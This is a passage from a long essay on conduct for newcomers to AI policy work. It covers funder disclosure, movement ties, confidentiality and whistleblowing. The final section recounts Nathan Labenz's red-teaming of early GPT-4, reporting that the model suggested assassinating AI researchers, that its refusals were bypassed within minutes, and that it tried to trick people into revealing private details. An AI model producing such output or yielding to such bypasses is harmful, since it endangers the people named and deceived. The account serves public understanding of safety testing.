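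Cruz asked the foundation to list everyone who worked there on a temporary assignment, with their titles, offices and duties. In September he asked RAND's chief executive to identify all staff and fellows who had worked with or for the federal government, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024). A junior fellow could therefore be listed for a Senate inquiry without being accused of anything.

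### The Washington Examiner's two articles

In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* connected Horizon to export controls on advanced AI chips. According to Horizon's own profiles, two fellows had worked on these controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. The article also reported that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

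Banks might well have introduced the bill anyway, since national security conservatives have their own reasons to keep advanced chips from China. The article also includes evidence against a coordinated plan. Horizon had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats, and some fellows had published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI.

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published a second article, based on documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act about Matheny's time in the Biden White House, before he joined RAND. Matheny, who had been CSET's founding director, used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to hire Ben Buchanan, the director of a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity. Buchanan was a senior figure, not a newcomer, and the article doesn't mention Horizon.

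The documents show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits while he worked at the White House and that the federal government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers covered the cost. That is narrower than the headline's claim that a nonprofit "shaped Biden-era AI policy". Buchanan later helped design limits on chip exports to China. The article notes that Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, wanted to keep such limits. But the Anthropic letter it cites dates from 2025, after Biden left office, so it can't show that the company influenced Buchanan's decisions at the White House. The article also concedes that his ties to CSET don't mean its donors dictated his views. Buchanan said he followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

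Regardless of who funded CSET, it is reasonable to ask whether Matheny should have recruited a colleague from the think tank he had founded.

| Case | What is documented | What the coverage suggests but doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellows in Senate offices, 2023 | Open Philanthropy paid for the first group, and some fellows worked on AI in offices that were writing AI bills | Fellows steered the bills towards their funder's priorities or helped AI companies |
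| The fellow in Banks's office, 2025 | Banks hosted a fellow and introduced a chip export bill | The fellow shaped the bill |
| Buchanan's appointment to the Biden White House, reported in 2026 | Matheny recruited him from CSET, and the government reimbursed Georgetown | Money from Open Philanthropy explains the chip export policy |

### What changed for the fellows

No public record shows that a Horizon fellow lost a job, a placement or a security clearance because of this coverage. Offices kept accepting fellows, as the placement with Banks shows, and Horizon advertised for a new group starting in 2027. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated assessment by an organisation that advises donors, says that Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows and that all who finished had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge is a friendly source, since it recommends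 giving to Horizon, and its assessment may not cover the later articles.

Other effects are harder to trace. Some offices may have given a fellow less to do on AI or turned down an applicant without saying why, and some people considering the programme may have decided against it. The coverage also made the funding easier to find, so a fellow who joins now should expect an interviewer or a political opponent to know about it.

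### Whether private money distorts the agenda

Critics argue that a funder can shape policy without telling anyone what to write. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that a focus on existential dangers would lead lawmakers to neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write a White House AI policy document, said that Congress has little time for technology and may act on it only once. If he is right, the time staffers spend on extinction leaves less for other issues. Horizon says it refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. That rule doesn't address the criticism, because a donor who pays for specialists in AI and biosecurity raises the profile of those subjects without asking for any particular outcome.

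Raji also feared that licensing would protect established companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine replied that rules on the most advanced models would burden the richest companies most and give smaller developers an advantage. Moskovitz had promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. This largely answers the charge that he would profit personally, but some conflict remains, because the charity has more to give away if Anthropic does well, and some of the people it pays advise on rules for Anthropic.

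Defenders of the fellowships say that the government needs the help. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and has had trouble paying for technical staff since. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden described congressional offices as "woefully underfunded and understaffed" and called outside fellowships essential for recruiting specialists. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, his follow-up that December, quotes the aide and reports what else offices were relying on:

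- Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money for six new AI fellows in the Senate. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, a long-established nonprofit, ran the scheme and chose the fellows. Horizon gave it $150,000.
- TechCongress, which had started with money from the co-founder of LinkedIn, placed fellows in offices working on AI but no longer accepted corporate donations.
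- The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had two technology fellows, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook.

Industry also pays for congressional staff to travel. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) describes visits to technology companies paid for by a group full of lobbyists for firms such as OpenAI. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported in June that a dozen aides had flown to Austin to meet companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

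This shows that Open Philanthropy's method was common in Washington, not that it was harmless. Stretton, who criticised Horizon, objected to the company-funded fellowships for the same reason. The argument about expertise is better, since a staffer with no technical adviser may end up asking a company's lobbyist. Travis Moore founded TechCongress after doing roughly that as a congressional aide. But the shortage of expertise doesn't justify drawing specialists from one donor's priority areas, and it would be better for Congress to pay for its own, as both Zwetsloot and the Wyden aide said.

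How much the money distorted the agenda depends partly on how dangerous advanced AI is. People who think the danger is large will see the fellowships as correcting neglect of the problem, while people who think it is remote will see them as a waste of attention. Neither side has published a comparison of offices with and without fellows, so the evidence shows that funders gained access but doesn't measure their influence. Both sides can still agree that officials should know who is paying their advisers.

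### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Donors with no interest in AI risk cause the same problem, and so do companies. In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians helped create it. The announcement didn't mention that OpenAI was paying for the work. On December 20 OpenAI said its new model, o3, had solved about a quarter of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support at about the same time.

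In January 2025 an Epoch contractor posting on LessWrong as Meemi wrote that many of those who had worked on the benchmark hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in reply that the organisation had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing who was funding the work, or that OpenAI could see much of the dataset, until around the time o3 was launched. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it hadn't named the company. Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to tell contributors. He promised that it would tell future contributors from the start about funding, access to data and intended use.

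OpenAI had the questions and solutions for much of the benchmark, under a verbal agreement not to train its models on them. Nobody has shown that it broke the agreement, and Epoch was holding back some problems so that it could check OpenAI's results independently. Even so, people who read about o3's score in December had little reason to suspect that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Contributors also couldn't make an informed choice about taking part. Carina Hong, a Stanford mathematics student, reported that six of them had not known about OpenAI's privileged access and that most were unsure they would have taken part if they had.

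Once Epoch had signed, it had few good options. It could probably have told contributors, "We have a sponsor whose name we can't disclose yet, so please take that into account before you join." A newcomer who recruits people for a project like this should ask her manager for a similar statement to give them. If the contract isn't final, she should also ask for the right to name the sponsor to everyone who does the work.

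### Four disclosure policies

A newcomer can choose among four policies, unless her employer or a contract has already chosen for her.

| Policy | Cost to the newcomer | Cost to the host office | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mention the funder | She looks deceptive if someone finds out | It may hear about the tie from a journalist and have to defend it unprepared | People can't take the tie into account |
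| Answer if asked | She has to know the answer, and may seem evasive if nobody thought to ask | It must remember to ask before accepting her | Only people who already suspect a tie will learn of it |
| List it on a biography page | Opponents can find and collect the information | Critics can do the same for the whole office | Few people check the page before a meeting |
| State it at the start of every meeting or paper | Some listeners will discount what she says, even on unrelated subjects | Visitors may think she represents her funder | Very little, though people may stop noticing a routine statement |

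There are some reasons not to name a donor. A research assistant has no control over who funds her employer, and a listener who hears a billionaire's name may stop listening to a sound argument. Some donors also have good reason to fear harassment. The *Donor guidelines* of Brookings, a Washington think tank, discourage anonymous gifts but allow some after a case-by-case review. If her employer has promised a donor anonymity, a newcomer can't name the donor, but she can say that an anonymous donor supported the work.

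Disclosure doesn't prevent criticism either. Horizon listed its fellows publicly and still faced accusations of secrecy. The fellowships "presented by" Google and Facebook disclosed their funding about as openly as possible, but Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, called the labels "corporate NASCAR-style logos" and the arrangement almost certainly unethical. He objected to the payment itself, so disclosing it could not resolve his objection.

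For most newcomers, the best approach is to list the funder on a biography page and also mention it whenever the funder has a known interest in the subject under discussion. The most common policy among people who mean to be honest is to wait until asked, but an official who has never heard of Horizon won't ask who funds it. A fellow funded by Open Philanthropy should say so in a meeting about licensing advanced AI, but needn't bring it up in a meeting about farm subsidies. She should also tell her host office about the funding before she accepts a placement, rather than assume that the fellowship's staff have done so.

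A disclosure should say who pays her, who stands behind the payer and what that funder wants. In a meeting, a Horizon fellow could say:

"The Horizon Institute pays my salary, and much of its early money came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which also funds work on catastrophic risks from AI."

If it is true, she can add that she takes direction from the senator's staff and that neither organisation has seen her memo. Readers learn nothing useful from a phrase such as "with philanthropic support", and they can miss the donor that matters in a list of forty.

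Sometimes she won't be able to trace the money to its original donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists 2024 grants to Horizon of $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both organisations manage donor-advised funds, which let people give to charity without being named in the recipient's public filings. A fellow whose pay depends on such grants should name the donors she knows about and say that others gave through intermediaries.

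Foreign funding can make disclosure a legal duty. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires some people who try to influence American policy on behalf of a foreign organisation to register with the Justice Department. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), Cruz asked the department to investigate whether foreign groups had failed to register, and singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit. This was only an accusation. The Act has exemptions, including one for some academic work, and a newcomer can't judge from a job description whether they apply. If a foreign organisation pays her to meet American officials, she should ask her employer's lawyer before the first meeting whether she needs to register. Telling the officials who funds her does not count as registering.

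## Movement ties and former employers

A newcomer who is open about who pays her salary may hesitate to mention other ties, such as having joined effective altruism at university or worked for an AI company that has since fallen out with the government. Officials sometimes hold such ties against people, and effective altruists disagree about whether to disclose them.

### Why effective altruism became costly

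Effective altruism and government were wary of each other early on, according to one policy worker who began as a civil servant and kept quiet about belonging to the movement. The wariness grew in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed owing its customers billions of dollars. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's best-known donor and had said he wanted to get rich to give the money away. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. He had also spent tens of millions of dollars on American elections, so the scandal touched politicians who had no interest in cryptocurrency.

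Nearly all members had nothing to do with the fraud, but it strengthened an old suspicion that people who calculate the greatest good will excuse bad means. Long afterwards, a member discussing how to describe the movement still felt the need to rule out "the ends always justify the means".

Press coverage of Open Philanthropy's fellows in Congress then added a suspicion of hidden influence, which conservative outlets have continued to raise. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that Humans First, an AI campaign with a following among Trump's supporters, grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety and got its early funding from Open Philanthropy. The article also cites the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, which put the movement's spending over six years at $5.9 billion. That total includes left-of-centre causes and general grantmaking,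 so it is a poor measure of spending on AI policy.

Many critics also treat effective altruism and Anthropic as one thing, with some grounds. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who is closely associated with the movement and married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. The Daily Wire's *Are Biden-Era AI Ties Behind Pentagon Showdown In Trump's War Department?* prominently features a complaint that President Biden's AI staff went straight to Anthropic when his term ended. A newcomer who once attended a student group may have no connection with the company or with Biden, but a hostile reader can easily assume they have both.

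Hostility to Anthropic within the Trump administration makes that assumption more damaging. Fortune (2026) reports that no other technology company has faced comparable attacks from Trump officials, and attributes the conflict largely to Anthropic's refusal to flatter the White House. But Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) contrasts Defense Secretary Hegseth, who openly disdains the company, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom one source called "the more reasonable actor". A newcomer with one of these ties should therefore find out about attitudes in the office she is applying to.

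### Two members who chose openness and one who hedged

The policy worker who stayed quiet had told only trusted people about effective altruism, avoided any permanent record of belonging to it and sometimes deliberately kept a distance from it. This kept some options open, including running for office. They later decided to be more open, because most people they met either hadn't heard of the movement or thought fairly well of it once they understood it. They also wanted others to see that ordinary people give money to effective charities.

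This is encouraging, but the writer had less to lose by then. They had left the civil service for an organisation with public links to the movement, so staying silent would no longer have hidden much. They also planned to keep deciding what to say in each setting. A first-year fellow who wants to work for many different politicians has more to lose.

Someone suggested that the policy worker describe themselves as "moderately EA" (short for effective altruism). The policy worker refused because it wasn't true. They cared about the welfare of shrimp and thought people badly neglected risks to humanity's survival, and few outsiders would call those views moderate. They preferred to say that they belonged to the movement, tried to ask what would do the most good, and didn't endorse everything done in its name. A full-time organiser of effective altruism groups said that a similar description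 worked well. The policy worker's version is a good model because it admits the tie and corrects the most likely misunderstanding.

In 2024, one member argued for being open about the affiliation and objected to the habit of hiding it without thinking about the consequences. If only famous sympathisers speak up, outsiders see a few celebrities and no ordinary members. The member had lost a possible job offer partly for being public about the movement, though they said there was more to the story. Nine months later they were content, and thought an employer who objected would probably have been a bad match. They also admitted they hadn't been short of money at the time. A newcomer who needs the next job to keep a visa or pay rent can't treat a rejection so lightly.

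One commenter talked freely about effective altruism in person and displayed a LinkedIn badge for people who pledge to give away part of their income, but removed their surname from their account on the movement's forum. They described this as insurance against a roughly 5% chance that the movement's reputation would get worse and they would later want a job outside it. They expected that most readers could still work out the surname. The precaution takes little effort and does little harm, since it doesn't mislead anyone who asks, but a serious background check would still reveal their connection to the movement.

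### Does hiding a tie make discovery worse?

People who favour openness often warn that a hidden tie does more damage when it comes out than it would have done if disclosed at the start. They are probably right, but that doesn't settle whether a newcomer should disclose a tie, because one that never comes out does her no harm.

Suppose a newcomer loses an amount *c* if an employer knows about her tie to a movement, for example through a lower chance of getting the job. If she hides the tie and the employer discovers it, she loses a further *k*. With a chance of discovery *p*, her average loss from hiding the tie is *p* × (*c* + *k*), while her loss from disclosing it is *c*. Disclosure therefore leads to a smaller average loss whenever *k* is greater than *c* × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

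| Chance that the tie comes out | Openness is cheaper if hiding adds more than |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 times the original cost |
| 50% | the original cost |
| 65% | about half the original cost |
| 80% | a quarter of the original cost |

The warning is much stronger for a tie that is already on a public web page than for one that few people could trace. The chance that a tie will surface also grows over a career. If it has a 10% chance of surfacing in any one year, it has about a 65% chance of surfacing within ten. A newcomer who expects to stay in policy should consider the longer period, since she will probably have more to lose in year nine than in year one.

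The extra harm from hiding a tie is harder to estimate. In the FrontierMath dispute, contributors objected mainly to learning so late that OpenAI was paying, which suggests that concealment can do more damage than the tie itself. But that case involved a company's money, and newcomers caught hiding a movement tie rarely become public examples. Openness doesn't guarantee better treatment, as the Horizon Institute found.

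The extra harm from hiding a tie to the movement depends partly on what the applicant did to hide it. An employer is unlikely to feel deceived because she left a charitable pledge off her CV, but may well feel deceived if he asked about effective altruism and she said she had only read about it, when she had run a student group. The policy worker's habit of deliberate distancing was riskier than their silence.

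The calculation leaves out the effect on other people. In the 2023 dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, habryka and OliviaJ discussed Leahy and Alfour's charge that people who soften their views on AI are lying. OliviaJ agreed that when people don't state their full beliefs, they make it harder for everyone else to be honest. Hiding affiliations has the same effect. If twenty staffers belong to a movement and only one admits it, she looks like the odd one out, and an official who later learns about the other nineteen may wonder what else they have kept from him.

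OliviaJ nevertheless thought that "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words. She had once felt much as Leahy and Alfour did, and worked at their company for about half a year, but became more sympathetic to people working with government after she moved to Washington. habryka sympathised with some of those people's worries about communication but not others. OliviaJ also mentioned the idea of a "portfolio", in which some people are open and others more private, and asked how many should be in each group.

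A portfolio is reasonable if individuals choose their own place in it, but it becomes deceptive if a group agrees that some members will deny a connection so that officials think they are independent. For example, four people who present the same proposal to a Senate office should disclose it if they developed the proposal together, whether or not they mention the movement.

### Collin Burns and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

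People can lose a post because of a past employer even if they have hidden nothing. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. He lost the post within days. Burns was moving from technical research into government, but he was not a typical newcomer because he was starting at the top.

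The Commerce Department's account came first. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quoted a spokesman announcing that Chris Fall, a scientist who served in Trump's first administration, would be the next director of CAISI. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. By this account, Burns was still being onboarded when Commerce picked someone else. According to a note under the article, an earlier version had described him as leaving CAISI.

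The Washington Post published a different account the next day. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign as director after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* says the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to the company.

The two accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job, but not on why he lost it, because the Commerce Department never gave a reason. The Post's version explains more, since the department had presumably read his CV before choosing him, and something must have changed in those few days. But it is less well corroborated than it looks, because several outlets seem to repeat the Post. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* is more careful, saying that the removal "was attributed in part"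 to antipathy towards Anthropic. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the department to justify the removal. He wrote that "many believe" hostility to Burns's former employer drove it, but this is an opponent's summary of opinion and adds no new evidence.

The timing supports the Post's account. A Brookings podcast recounts Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic over military use of its models, which came two months before Burns was removed. On April 17, days before the removal, the Washington Examiner published its article linking Biden's AI staff to a funder with a stake in Anthropic. Nothing shows that anyone in the White House acted on the article. The government also continued to deal with the company in other ways. Mitchell notes a report that the National Security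 Agency was using Anthropic's new model, Mythos Preview, at the time.

Burns had just left Anthropic, whose models CAISI evaluates, so the public could fairly question Burns's impartiality as director. Under federal ethics rules, for a year after leaving an employer, officials should generally stay out of specific matters in which it is a party if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless an ethics official approves. Stepping aside from work on one of the leading developers would have been a serious handicap for a CAISI director, and the department could have cited it but didn't. A past job at an AI company doesn't rule people out of CAISI either. Transformer says CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI.

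None of these accounts reports any indiscretion by Burns, such as leaking information, insulting an official or concealing his work at Anthropic, and none mentions effective altruism. A newcomer can follow every norm of discretion and still lose a post because of where she used to work.

Nimitz Tech's *Weekly 04-27-2026* (2026), a policy newsletter, mentions concerns about a lack of internal vetting as well as about Burns's ties to Anthropic. If that is right, the people who chose him knew about those ties, but the people who could overrule the choice did not, or had not thought about them. Burns might have lost the post anyway if someone had raised the matter earlier, but he would have found out before his appointment became news.

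Fall didn't last long either, resigning in July after three months. Curi quotes a Commerce official as saying his appointment was always intended to be temporary, but that was not in the April statement announcing it. Newcomers should treat official explanations of personnel decisions with some caution, including those that flatter the person who left.

### Preparing for an interview or a security form

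Whether someone must mention a tie depends on the kind of tie and the job. The table covers US federal posts. Vetting rules differ in other countries, and forms change, so applicants should read the current instructions.

| Tie | Must she declare it? | Should she volunteer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Past job at an AI company | Yes, on the standard clearance questionnaire, which covers ten years of employment | Yes, to whoever has the final say |
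| Shares in an AI company, held by her or her spouse | Yes, if the post requires financial disclosure, subject to minimum values | Yes, to the ethics office, even if the post doesn't require a form |
| Paid job at an effective altruism organisation | Yes, as employment | Yes, if the new job touches its work |
| Unpaid post, such as treasurer of a charity | Often, if the post requires financial disclosure | Yes, if she still holds it or it bears on the job |
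| Attending conferences, pledging to give, posting on a forum | Generally no | Only if it bears on the job, but she should answer truthfully if asked |

The clearance questionnaire's questions about membership mainly concern organisations that support terrorism or political violence, so an applicant doesn't have to list effective altruism as a movement. But she may have to mention it in other sections. If she spent a summer working for an effective altruism charity in London, for example, the job belongs in her employment history, and close friends she made there who aren't American may belong in the section on foreign contacts. A deliberately false answer can bring up to five years in prison.

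A newcomer can prepare for both the form and the interview in an evening:

1. She lists her employers, fellowships, unpaid posts, shares and close relationships with people at AI companies, with dates. She uses the same list for every application so that her answers match.
2. She checks the list against each form and asks the security or ethics office about anything doubtful, in writing. A friend who filled in the form last year isn't a reliable guide.
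3. She marks whatever a journalist could use to embarrass the office. If the job involves the subject or the company concerned, she raises it herself, normally once the office shows serious interest and always before she accepts.
4. She asks who can still block the appointment, and whether they know. For a political post this usually includes the White House personnel office. She shouldn't resign from her current job until she has an answer.

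As a last step, someone in Burns's position could ask, "Before I give notice, could you confirm that everyone who has to approve this knows I worked at Anthropic until March?" The office may find the question awkward, and it could prompt someone to object, but an objection then would do her much less harm than one in her first week.

Interviewers may also ask directly about the movement. Someone who ran a student group could reply, "Yes, I ran the group at my university, and I still give to some of the charities it recommends. I don't agree with everything people do under that name." If she has drifted away, she can say when and why. She needn't explain her beliefs about animals or the distant future when applying to an office that works on broadband. If the job concerns AI risk, she should be as honest about how dangerous she thinks AI is as she would be in a meeting with an official.

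She should never deny a tie that exists, even with an answer that is literally true. Effective altruism has no formal membership, so "I'm not a member" is misleading from someone who has worked for two of the movement's charities. "I don't use the label, but I've worked for two organisations that do" is honest. She can decline to answer an interview question that seems improper, but on a government form she should ask the security office before leaving anything blank.

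An interviewer who learns that a newcomer belongs to the movement may ask whether a colleague does too. The newcomer can say, "You'd have to ask him." The exception is an official background investigation, where she must not lie about a colleague or herself.

Protecting a future career in government is not, by itself, a good reason to turn down a job at Anthropic or leave the movement. Administrations change, and a company that one White House shuns may supply staff to the next. Someone who expects to apply for a political post under the current administration has a stronger reason to consider either step, and should ask people who recently went through the process which ties caused trouble.

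## When confidentiality should give way

Most of the rules so far protect someone who trusted the newcomer, such as a staffer who sent her a draft bill or a company that let her test a model. But some promises to keep quiet would hide something the law lets her report, and others protect only the person who asked for them. A newcomer who has learned discretion well may keep these promises even when she shouldn't.

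### Promises that do not bind

A contract generally can't stop a newcomer from reporting a suspected crime to the authority that deals with it, though it can stop her from giving company secrets to a competitor or a newspaper. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. In Britain, a clause that would prevent a worker from making a disclosure protected by whistleblowing law is void, and EU law has a similar rule. A person with a security clearance, however, may report wrongdoing that involves classified information only to people authorised to receive that information.

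These exceptions cover the act of reporting and little else. Someone who may tell a regulator about a false safety claim still can't post the test data online, show it to a friend at a think tank or take home a folder of unrelated files.

Informal requests are harder to judge because usually no statute applies. A newcomer can ask whom her silence would protect. A mentor who asks a fellow not to repeat an aide's private remark is protecting the aide. But if he asks her not to tell the fellowship's staff that he made a pass at her, or that he put his name on her memo, he is protecting himself, and she doesn't owe him silence even if she agreed to it. Nor do staff owe silence to a director who asks them not to mention a harassment complaint because the news would hurt the cause. In the United States, the Speak Out Act of 2022 makes nondisclosure clauses signed before a dispute unenforceable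 in cases of sexual harassment or assault.

A fact isn't worth exposing just because it would embarrass someone. A think tank's quarrel over strategy, for example, is an ordinary private matter that a junior employee can reasonably keep quiet out of loyalty. Sometimes the decision to disclose also belongs to someone else. If a colleague confides in a newcomer that their manager harassed her, the colleague should decide whether to report it, though the newcomer can offer to go with her.

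### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign. His refusal put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Aschenbrenner also refused to sign and gave up equity as a result.

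The day after the Vox report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI power over former employees' equity. His signature weakens his claim that he hadn't known, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clause. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI had dropped the promise not to criticise the company from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual. They still had to protect confidential information.

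Sayidali and colleagues credit OpenAI's reversal to media coverage and say that the law offered little protection. They are arguing for a stronger law, but the timing supports them, because OpenAI gave way before any court or regulator had acted. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported on a complaint to the SEC alleging that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. If that allegation is true, the requirement was not binding.

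The secrecy clause may have misled the public more than the ban on criticism did, because people who noticed that former employees said nothing bad about OpenAI had no way to know that a contract might be the reason. A newcomer who leaves a company should therefore take the exit papers home, ask what she loses by refusing to sign, and show them to her own lawyer. If she signs a promise not to criticise the company, she should at least keep the right to tell people she signed it.

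In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them came from legal conduct. The signatories asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They accepted that staff should use that route first once it existed, but wanted them to be free to speak publicly until then.

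### An order for raising a concern

A newcomer should normally start with the person closest to the problem and go further only if that fails.

| Step | Whom to tell | What it risks | What would justify skipping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person concerned | Someone acting in bad faith can hide the evidence | She suspects deliberate wrongdoing, or the person has mistreated her |
| 2 | Her supervisor | He may bury the concern or treat her as the problem | He is involved, or already knows and has done nothing |
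| 3 | The board or, in a US federal agency, the inspector general | Directors may ask the managers she is complaining about, who then learn her name | Directors are involved, or the harm will come before they can act |
| 4 | A regulator or legislature | She may have no legal protection if she reports to the wrong office or discloses too much | Officials already know and have failed to act, or people are in immediate danger |
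| 5 | The press | She has the least legal protection and no control over the story | This is the last resort, so she can simply stop before it |

The early steps also let a worried employee check whether she is right. If she goes to a reporter on her own, she may be missing something her colleagues have noticed. The same is true of an optimistic colleague who publishes a dangerous paper on his own.

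Some whistleblower laws set a similar order. New York generally expects an employee to try to notify her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions if, for example, she reasonably fears that the employer will destroy evidence, or the danger to the public is imminent and serious. The EU's whistleblower directive lets people go straight to the authorities, but its protection for going to the press applies mainly when official channels have failed, the danger is imminent, or a report to the authorities would probably bring retaliation or no result.

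Wanting credit for the discovery or being annoyed by a slow reply is no reason to skip a step. Before the first step she should write a dated account of what she saw. Before the third she should speak to a lawyer, who has to keep the conversation confidential. She shouldn't forward documents to a personal account, because that gives her employer a simple reason to dismiss her.

Suppose a junior researcher at a nonprofit that evaluates AI models reads in a company's new safety report that a model passed a dangerous-capability test. Her notes show that it failed twice. The most likely explanation is a copying error, so she can write to her contact at the company, "Your table lists the model as passing, but I recorded two failures in March. Have I misread it?" This discloses nothing, because the company already has the results.

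If the answer is evasive, her manager should take over, since he knows what the contract allows the nonprofit to dispute in public. After that, the nonprofit's director could write to the company's board. California's AI transparency law, SB 53, forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the next step would be to report the statement to the state's attorney general. The company could defend itself by showing that it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A reporter would want to see her notes, which the contract protects.

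Even people who follow the order can lose their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the accusation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, which makes retaliation hard to prove.

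### Nathan Labenz and the early version of GPT-4

In August 2022 OpenAI gave some customers early access to the model that became GPT-4. One was Nathan Labenz, the founder of Waymark, which makes video advertisements with AI. He was an established entrepreneur but new to safety testing. Impressed and alarmed by the model, he asked to join OpenAI's red team, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour before release. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an essay from November 2023, Labenz says the team had about 30 members, half of them active. He worked on the team unpaid for two months, about 80 hours a week.

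The first version did whatever he asked. When he played an extremist who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating people in the field and named some. OpenAI later supplied a version that was supposed to refuse such requests, but he got past its refusals within minutes. Staff told him they couldn't reproduce the problem, so he sent screenshots.

Labenz thought GPT-4 was safe enough to release, and told OpenAI so. But he worried about its successors, because the models seemed to be improving faster than the company's ability to control them. When he asked whether there was a plan, staff said there was but they couldn't describe it. He warned them he felt obliged to tell someone above them. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that they neither agreed nor objected.

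Labenz then consulted a few friends in AI safety research and described what the model could do. They advised him not to go outside the company and put him in touch with a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration but had never used the model. Labenz urged the board member to try it and to find out whether safety work was keeping up, and the board member promised to look into it.

Soon afterwards the red team's managers told him on a video call that they had heard he was talking to people outside OpenAI, and removed him from the programme. He later worked out that a fellow tester he had consulted had reported him. He believes the tester feared that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build others, a risk Bostrom calls an idea hazard. The director wrote that the team had accused him of "indiscretions" and that the board would handle the matter internally.

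Labenz considered going to a newspaper or a member of Congress, but decided to wait. Weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT with a weaker model, and when he tried his old prompts on it, the safeguards worked much better. He emailed the team to say he was reassured, but warned that keeping testers uninformed could radicalise some of them. By his account, OpenAI replied that it had learned a lot and would do some things differently. The public knows OpenAI's side, including its reason for removing him, largely through Labenz.

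His opinion of OpenAI kept improving, and by late 2023 he thought it had started slowly on safety but had since earned a lot of trust. He pointed to Altman's public warnings about extinction, the company's promise to allow independent audits, and the superalignment team, which was to get 20% of its computing power. But OpenAI dissolved that team in May 2024, the month the exit agreements became public.

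Labenz also had a commercial reason to stay on good terms, since OpenAI's website featured Waymark as a customer. He admits this was part of why he kept quiet about a flaw he had reported repeatedly. For months after release, GPT-4 would still try to trick a person into giving away private details if he told it to act as a criminal. But he published the flaw in the same essay that praised the company, so commercial interest doesn't fully explain his milder view.

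He told the story in November 2023, days after the board dismissed Altman. He doubted that his warning had led to the dismissal. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, added that nearly everyone involved denied that the dispute was about a specific safety issue.

### Whether Labenz broke a confidence

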